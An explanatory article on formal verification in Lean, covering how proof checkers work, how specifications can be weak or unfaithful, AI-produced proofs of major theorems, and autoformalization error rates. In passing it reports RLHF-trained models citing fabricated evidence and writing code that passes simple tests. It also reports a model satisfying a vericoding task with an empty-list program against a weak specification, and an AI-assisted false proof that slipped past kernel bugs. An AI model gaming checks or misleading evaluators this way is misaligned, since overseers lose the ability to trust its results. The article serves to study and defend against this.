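# Formal specification as the remaining human judgment in machine-verified AI output

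## What a proof checker checks and what a specification is

Formal verification means proving, in a language a computer can process, that a theorem holds or that a program does what its author requires. The statements and proofs are written in a proof assistant, software that lets a machine check every step. Examples include Rocq, Isabelle and Agda, but AI developers mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. For decades formal verification remained a specialty because writing the proofs took so much expert labour. AI systems now write many such proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean in early 2026 to solve Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years.

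A machine can check a proof of any length, but it checks the proof against a formal specification, a statement in a precise logical language of what a proof, program or system must satisfy. Somebody has to judge whether the specification expresses what people wanted. How hard that judgment is and how often it is wrong determine whether machine checking removes human judgment from high-stakes AI work, reduces it, or only moves it to the specification.

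### Why AI developers want work that a machine can check

Most of what a language model writes can't be tested for quality automatically, so developers rely on people to judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those scores, then train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. This training reinforces anything that raises a score, including features that only make an answer look right.

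Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often a model's output looks right to people with how often it is right. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then hired 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the outputs under time limits of three and ten minutes. Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the model was trained, but the share of correct programs barely rose. On the reading task, with one of the two reward models, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The question-answering model learned to cite fabricated evidence, and the programming model produced faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

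Both models were very small by present standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a patient expert would do with a 2026 model. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found an effect in the same direction. RLHF pushed more than 80% of responses to the top rating and also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

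A proof checker prevents this, since tone and confidence have no effect on whether a proof passes. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) counts proof writing among the best uses of language models because an invented step does no harm. The checker rejects the proof, and the AI agent has to try again. The checker's result also works as a training signal, since it doesn't require a rater. On Lean's home page, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind credits Lean's verification with helping to make possible AlphaProof, a mathematics system that learns by reinforcement. The checker checks only correctness, so trivial results also pass. In the Simons Foundation's article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

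### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

A Lean user imports the definitions and earlier theorems needed for a new statement, writes the statement, and proves it, usually with tactics, which are programs that write pieces of proof. Lean translates the result into a fully explicit proof in a much plainer core language. The kernel, the proof assistant's small core program, then accepts or rejects that proof.

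The kernel is deliberately small. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely. The tools that produce a proof can be full of bugs, or can be AI systems, without endangering the result. *What is the kernel?* calls this property the de Bruijn criterion. A reader needs to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the search that found it. The kernel could also have bugs, so other people have written independent ones. Slides from Lean (2026) list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and if two of them disagree, at least one has a bug.

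Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, use a theorem that many readers will have met at school. The geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds their average:

```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The keyword `theorem` declares a theorem named `sqrt_mul_le_half_add`. In `(a b : ℝ)` the colon means "of type", so a and b are real numbers. `(ha : 0 ≤ a)` is the assumption that a is at least zero, which the proof can refer to as `ha`, and `(hb : 0 ≤ b)` is the same assumption about b. The colon at the end of the first line separates the assumptions from the conclusion, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. Everything after `:=` is the proof. `by` opens a series of tactics, and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning.

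The missing proof is short on paper. Since (a + b)² − 4ab = (a − b)², which is never negative, ab is at most ((a + b)/2)². The assumptions `ha` and `hb` ensure that a + b is not negative, so taking square roots gives the conclusion. With a = b = −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so without these assumptions the theorem would be false and no proof of it could pass.

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read what follows `:=`, however long it is. Someone still needs to read the statement before it, including the definitions behind symbols such as ℝ, √ and ≤, which come from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept contributions.

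Human experts audit those definitions because an error in one can make a theorem trivial without changing its wording. Lean's home page defines a prime as a number n such that 1 < n and no k strictly between 1 and n divides n. Without "1 < n", the number 1 would be prime, because nothing lies strictly between 1 and 1. The theorem that every number above 1 has a prime factor would then be trivial, since 1 divides everything, and the kernel would accept a proof that used 1 as the factor every time.

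### Preconditions and postconditions

Statements about programs have the same shape as the theorem above, with assumptions on one side and a conclusion on the other. A precondition P describes what a program may assume about its input, and a postcondition Q describes what it must guarantee about its output. "Verified" then has an exact meaning. For a program f:

> for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

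The postcondition Q refers to both the input and the output because most requirements relate the two. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition P, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The proof guarantees nothing for inputs that don't satisfy P. The course text *Specifications in Practice* has a routine that merges two lists, with the precondition that both are already in order. In Lean, the caller has to prove this before using the routine. In most languages nothing checks it, and the guarantee no longer holds if either list is out of order. The proof also doesn't cover anything that Q leaves out, such as running time.

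### The sorting example

Suppose the program should sort a list of numbers. Any list is a legitimate input, so P is always true. A natural first attempt at Q is that the output is in increasing order, meaning that no item is larger than one that comes after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies Q for every input, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order, so the program counts as verified. Requiring the output to be as long as the input does not help much. *Another classic mis-specification*, from University of Washington lecture slides, shows that overwriting an array with the numbers from 1 to n still meets the ordering condition.

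The fix is to also require that the output contain the same items as the input. If "same items" means only that each number in one list occurs somewhere in the other, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet the specification. The *Case Study* tutorial for F*, another proof-oriented language, starts from a specification with this gap and calls it "intentionally a bit weak". The full condition is that the output is a permutation of the input, so every number occurs equally often in both.

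| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | In increasing order | Same items, ignoring repeats | Same items, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the empty list | [ ] | yes | no | no |
| Overwrite with 1 to n | [1, 2, 3] | yes | no | no |
| Return the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| Sort and drop repeats | [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| Sort | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

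*Specifications in Practice* defines the finished condition in a few lines of Lean, requiring that for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. The definition is right, but the English beside it wrongly says that a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition alone. That program fails on any nonempty input. A program that returns its input unchanged would be a correct example. Lean doesn't catch the error because it checks the definition and ignores the prose around it.

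A weak specification accepts some outputs its author would reject, as "in increasing order" does on its own. A vacuous specification holds for trivial reasons. Suppose the author wants to exclude empty lists but types the precondition "length < 0" instead of "length > 0". No list has a negative length, so no input satisfies the precondition and every program passes.

A specification is faithful if it means what its author intended, so faithfulness depends on the author as well as the text. Requiring the output to be an ordered permutation of the input is faithful for sorting plain numbers, but may not be for sorting payroll records by surname. The postcondition in the University of Texas at Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* lets two records with the same key come out in either order. That suits an author who does not care about ties, but is too weak for one who needs tied records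 to keep their original order.

The empty-list program has also appeared outside the classroom. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs together with proofs that the programs met them. The specification for one task, sorting a list and removing repeats, required the result to be ordered and stated that a number x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model submitted a program that returned the empty list, with a valid proof. If the result is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. It also holds for any ordered, repeat-free selection from the input, because no clause requires an input item to appear. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly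 9% of the specifications too weak.

### A valid proof and the right statement

The word "verified" conflates whether the proof establishes the statement with whether the statement is the right one. In the empty-list submission, the kernel accepted the proof, but the statement was wrong. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, makes the same distinction. Its strictest procedure is for proofs that may be intended to mislead, among which it includes unreviewed AI output, and even that procedure assumes that a person has got the statement right.

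The hope for machine-checked AI work is that AI will reduce the labour of writing proofs. Kleppmann recalls that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. De Moura reports that one mathematician with an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem in three weeks, while the previous effort had taken dozens of contributors more than a year. If proofs take much less labour, people can verify code that nobody would have paid to verify before. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes the division of labour that would follow: a human writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small proof checker checks the proof. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI extend this arrangement from programs to an AI system's effects on the world.

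One objection to this is that nothing checks the statement itself. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* identifies the statement's meaning as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. One could write a second formal statement of what was intended and prove that the two agree, but then somebody has to judge whether the second captures the intent.

People who hold the hope often accept all this but dispute how much it matters. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats it as a gain that formalization means people only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification and calls that progress, since a specification is far quicker to write than a proof. He would let AI agents help translate between ordinary and formal language, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. How manageable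 it is depends on how often such translations go wrong. Liehr and colleagues add that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised by trying to spot the error in deliberately unfaithful translations.

De Moura goes further and writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs, but the proof for the empty-list submission also covered all inputs. His better argument is that attempting a proof exposes bad specifications, since wrong assumptions lead to steps that nobody can prove. This works for a specification that is false or demands too much. A weak specification is easier to prove than the right one, and a vacuous one is easier still, so the proof succeeds without exposing the problem.

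A programmer who writes a sorting routine can say what it should do, but De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device, a voting system or an AI safety monitor, where the specification encodes values as well as logic. He answers that a public formal specification does not resolve the disagreement but lets people inspect it.

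## What is left to read when a proof has been checked by machine

Mathematicians rarely disagree about what a theorem says, so mathematics is the easiest field in which to see how much a person must still read after a machine has checked a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules (Lean's word for files). No paper came with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

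The next day the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof, although nobody could have read it by then. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
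4. Could the proof rely on a flaw in the checker?

Whether the statements match is a question for a person. Software can answer the rest, provided that people set it up carefully.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard illustrates the problem with a definition that compiles without errors in any file that imports Mathlib. Lean ignores whatever follows a double dash, so the English translation on the right has no effect:

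```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ,       -- for all natural numbers a, b, c and n,
    n ≥ 3 →            -- if n is at least 3,
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n    -- then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so this code gives a statement a name and proves nothing. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the statement also needs the assumptions a > 0 and b > 0. (If a and b are positive and the two sides are equal, c has to be positive too.)

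Nobody could prove the faulty version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the missing assumption immediately. The name `FermatsLastTheorem` doesn't help a reader check the statement, because an author can give that name to any statement.

The Riemann hypothesis takes a little more reading. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend from the region where the sum converges to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, and it has strong consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran many of the checks on Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints Mathlib's statement, which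 reads as follows with a translation beside each part:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                             -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)             -- if ζ(s) = 0,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))    -- and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                        -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                        -- then the real part of s is 1/2
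```

The underscores mean that the three assumptions have no names. To judge the statement, a reader needs to know some facts about Lean that it does not show. The expression −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on only because ℕ starts at 0, the same convention that breaks Buzzard's version of Fermat. If ℕ started at 1, the excluded zeros would begin at −4, and −2 would be a counterexample. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so `riemannZeta` has a value at 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined. The assumption s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, which would make `1 / 2` equal 0, but `s.re` is a real number, so Lean reads the fraction as a real number too.

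The reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. This is the hard part, because its definition draws on a large body of analysis elsewhere in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that had already formalized the theory of these functions, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement therefore predates the proof, and nobody wrote it to suit the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the answer to Buzzard's question about matching is that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement.

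Alpöge's release contains four more theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to zeta. People have called this result the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland warns that the name here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, since some mathematicians use it for a wider family. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote out why each of the five formal statements means what its name suggests, in a check linked from Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

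### Does the code compile?

Code that does not compile proves nothing, and until 2026 it was rarely difficult to check whether code compiled. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

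Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize the same theorem since 2024, and Anthropic asked him to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, including ones that delete files. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

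The Lean and Mathlib communities counted dozens of people who had compiled the code for the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported proof file. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build matched the official ones byte for byte. The match matters because a doctored copy of Mathlib could contain a different zeta function under the same name.

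Machine checking lets anyone inspect a proof in principle, but in practice checking one on this scale now requires a large server. Sutherland estimates that running the full set of checks from his exported files takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. Projects are also still growing. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one project above 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and he concedes that the current way of running outside checkers can't handle projects of that size.

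### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean project can compile without proving its main theorem. The author may have left a `sorry` in another file, or declared the hard part as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's editor shows a check mark beside a finished theorem even when an earlier result it uses is incomplete.

The command `#print axioms` catches both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An unfinished proof shows up in the list as `sorryAx`. Three axioms belong to Lean's standard logic: `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (a rule that lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one). Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof found only these three.

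A subtler trick is to change what the statement means. Lean lets authors define their own notation and write programs that alter how Lean reads a file, so a theorem can look right on the screen and say something else underneath. For proofs that may be trying to mislead, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool that Lean's *Comparator* documents. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a challenge file. It contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and it imports only libraries that the person trusts.
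2. The solver supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof.
3. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which can't run any code.
4. It checks that the theorem's statement is the same in both exports, together with every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
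6. It sends the exported proof through the kernel again, and through other checkers if the user asks for them.

If everything passes, the solver has proved the theorem in the challenge file, and nobody has to look at the solution. A solver who redefined `riemannZeta` would fail the comparison in step 4, because the definition in the solution would differ from the one in the challenge.

For the Riemann proof, the Lean community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator compared it with Alpöge's theorem, as did a comparison mode in con-leche, a newer checker whose author wrote the matching procedure independently. Both confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement. Sutherland's figures show how much this reduces the reading. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and contains 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), while the exported challenge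 takes up about 0.35 gigabytes and contains 51,692.

Even 51,692 declarations are far too many to read in a day. They cover everything in Lean and Mathlib that the five statements depend on, including the construction of the complex numbers. The certification relied on the reviewers who had accepted those definitions into Mathlib over the years, so most of the human judgment about this proof came before the proof existed.

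Comparator doesn't remove the need to write a good challenge. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to X, where the solver chooses X. The intended choice is "true" or "false", but a solver can set X to the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof a single step. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation calls for a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

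### Could the proof rely on a flaw in the checker?

All of this assumes that the kernel rejects invalid proofs. A soundness bug is an error that lets it accept one. Reading the statement carefully doesn't protect against such a bug, because a contradiction implies everything, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept one can then prove any statement, however faithfully it expresses the intended claim.

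Lean had such a bug until July 2026, as De Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to the developers, who pushed a fix within an hour. De Moura disclosed the details on 1 August.

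The error was in how the kernel handled nested types. A nested type refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To process a nested type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its own fields never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. Lean's front end, which reads ordinary source code, did catch the bad parameter. Only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could exploit the error, so a mathematician writing normal proofs would not have triggered it by accident.

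Lean's main defence against such errors is its independent kernels, since a mistake in one is unlikely to occur in another. That defence nearly failed here, because the false Collatz proof also passed an outdated copy of nanoda, the best-known outside kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That copy had a different bug from the one in Lean's kernel, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week earlier. The proof placed its bad expression where Lean's kernel never checked, and used a form of expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

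De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. This is fair for accidental errors but less reassuring against a capable AI system looking for a weakness in every checker at once, since the chance of two unrelated bugs coinciding is a poor guide to how hard it is to combine them on purpose. A cybersecurity model at OpenAI soon found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, though nanoda caught all of those. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked.

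Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been verified. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel in Lean, and proved it consistent. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one as long as set theory itself is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel and flaws in Lean's logic, but not errors in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the original's checking algorithm. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four extra kernels, and a single command runs a project through all of them.

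This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in that kernel would do harm only if it affected this particular proof. The theorem about con-leche is also a formal statement, and somebody has to judge whether it expresses the property a user of a proof checker needs. De Moura mentions work on simpler kernels that would make this easier to validate. But people have to read that statement only once for the result to apply to every proof con-leche checks, whereas each new theorem has its own statement to read.

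The Riemann proof was checked this way. Sutherland compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, which had a flaw that security researchers had found in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a bogus proof, so Lean's acceptance alone could not establish that the Riemann proof was valid. Nanoda accepted the whole exported proof after 28 minutes, and a current build of con-leche accepted it after a little over three. Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, accepted every module, although five of them first exceeded its default limit on computation. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not yet support one kind of type in it. By the time of the certification the following day, con-ron had also accepted the proof, as had several checkers by outside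 contributors.

With these results, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. They did not claim to understand the proof, and they looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument for the zeta function had reached 265 pages, and it still derived the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

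### Lean code that does not state the main theorem

The Riemann proof had exceptionally attentive readers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a collection more typical of what AI systems now produce. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes 722 papers in 372 groups, produced from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model.

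By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those, roughly 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement already, but it is not the conjecture. The kernel checks only the Lean code and cannot detect that the paper claims a more important theorem.

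OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it went ahead with the release before some of the formalizations were complete. The release notes, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes, describe the papers as at different stages of verification. The shorthand "checked in Lean" can mislead, because a reader will naturally take it to cover the theorem in the title.

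Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer observed in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had done so systematically for many of the papers. He had no reason to expect failures and thought that people just had not run the tests. An expert could probably check most of these statements without much trouble, but there are hundreds of them across most areas of mathematics, so checking them all would take a great many experts willing to spend time on somebody else's theorem.

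The same mismatch appears on a much smaller scale in *The Footprint Moved*, from the personal website Artificial Wasteland. The site's owner applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

### Statements that need thousands of lines of definitions

Buzzard's Fermat example takes seconds to judge because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other statements use objects that Mathlib does not yet define, so whoever writes the statement has to supply the definitions.

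The Hodge conjecture is an example. It predicts which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same sort inside it. Stating this formally requires, among other things, the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller shape its topological feature. Mathlib doesn't have this map. In November 2026 a contributor proposed a formal statement of the conjecture for Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. According to Buzzard's Xena Project post, the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Although the conjecture is still open and there is no proof to check, its statement gives a reader more to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis.

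The classification of finite simple groups has a finished proof and shows the same difficulty. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, like the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of "Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version in October. The company's staff spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines and found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed a correction or a detour.

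The theorem takes up about five lines, but those lines refer to every group on the list. The file containing them imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of the imported lines are crucial because they hold the definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so no Mathlib reviewer has looked at how Tau Ceti defines them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

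An error in the definitions could matter. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state the theorem as "every finite simple group is on the list." If a faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. If a faulty definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true, and perhaps easier to prove. Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, but it is much better evidence that no group is missing than that no extra groups were included.

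Checking the definitions directly is specialist work. The Monster, the largest sporadic group, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and its first construction used an algebra of dimension 196,884. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds fifteen of the 26 sporadic groups, not including the Monster, from error-correcting codes, lattices and finite geometries. For each group, it proves its size and that it is simple. Proving known properties like these is one way to test a definition.

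The number of lines in a proof turns out to be a poor guide to how much a person has to read:

| Theorem | Lines of Lean in the proof | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | A short statement about whole numbers |
| Riemann hypothesis, original proof | 17 million | A short statement that uses Mathlib's zeta function |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened proof | 76,000 | The same statement |
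| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | More than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein found the two theorem statements identical, and six kernels accepted the new version. The shorter proof greatly helps anyone who wants to understand the argument, but someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has as much to read as before, because the definitions behind the statement did not change.

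How much a person has to read depends on which definitions a statement needs and whether people have already reviewed them. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib's contributors and reviewers had already done the work on complex analysis, which now helps anyone who states a theorem about the zeta function. The sporadic groups could become as easy to refer to if experts reviewed their definitions and added them to Mathlib, but that review still proceeds at human speed. Mathlib has reached 2.5 million lines in nine years, while Tau Ceti, which AI systems write, had already passed 3 million by October 2026.

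## How often AI-written formal statements say the wrong thing

Mathlib's contributors have agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. Most claims have no agreed formal statement, and people increasingly ask AI systems to write one. Translating ordinary language into a formal language this way is called autoformalization. Proof autoformalization translates an argument, and Lean's kernel rejects the result if a step is wrong. Lean has no similar check for statement autoformalization, which translates only the claim, so it accepts a well-formed statement even if it means the wrong thing.

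### How an AI system writes a formal statement

Systems differ in their details, but most go through these steps:

1. The system receives a claim in ordinary language. A textbook exercise often needs rewriting first, because it gives an instruction ("show that …") and relies on notation from earlier in the chapter.
2. The system chooses definitions. It can search Mathlib for names and look up what they mean, and it has to write its own definition of anything Mathlib lacks.
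3. It drafts a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.
4. Lean compiles the draft and returns any error messages.
5. The system revises the draft and compiles it again, until the errors are gone or the budget runs out.
6. A person or another AI model compares the final statement with the original claim and judges whether it is faithful.

Compiling shows only that a statement is well formed, meaning that every name in it exists and every operation applies to the right kind of object. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had several models formalize the exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. Twelve of the theorems that GPT-5 wrote concluded only `True`, which Lean accepts whatever the exercise asked.

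Most errors are harder to see. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested an AI agent on textbook statements. One of them says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version followed the English closely. The textbook means a set in which every matrix has an inverse, but Mathlib gives every square matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three people graded the translation's faithfulness from 0 to 10 and gave it 10, 5 and 2.

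### What compiler feedback does to the meaning

The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and received 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Its outputs compiled for 198 of them (87.2%). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each compiled output, and Zhang and colleagues accepted the 131 (57.7% of the original 227) that both models scored at least 9 out of 10.

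Language models did the grading, so people checked both rejected and accepted outputs. Three reviewers read all 67 outputs that had compiled but failed the grading, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. Another reviewer read 70 of the accepted outputs and found 67 faithful. From these audits, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the agent's compiling statements do not match the textbook's meaning.

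They also switched the agent's tools on and off to see where the errors came from. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of those passed the grading. With compiler feedback alone, it produced 203 that compiled, and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number of statements that passed, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed from 9 to 76.

The way the agent works explains much of this. Error messages show the model when its code is malformed, but not when the code means the wrong thing, and a run ends as soon as the code passes in Lean. The model is instructed to check the meaning before it finishes, but nothing enforces this. Sometimes the easiest way to remove an error is to change the claim. In one exercise, an analytic function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and sends every loop to a loop that can be shrunk to a point without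 crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition is that for every loop there is some other loop that can be shrunk, which is always true because a loop that stays at one point meets the condition.

A long repair is a sign that the formal statement may be wrong. In runs with compiler feedback, 82.9% of the statements passed when the agent finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Part of the difference is surely that harder statements take more steps.

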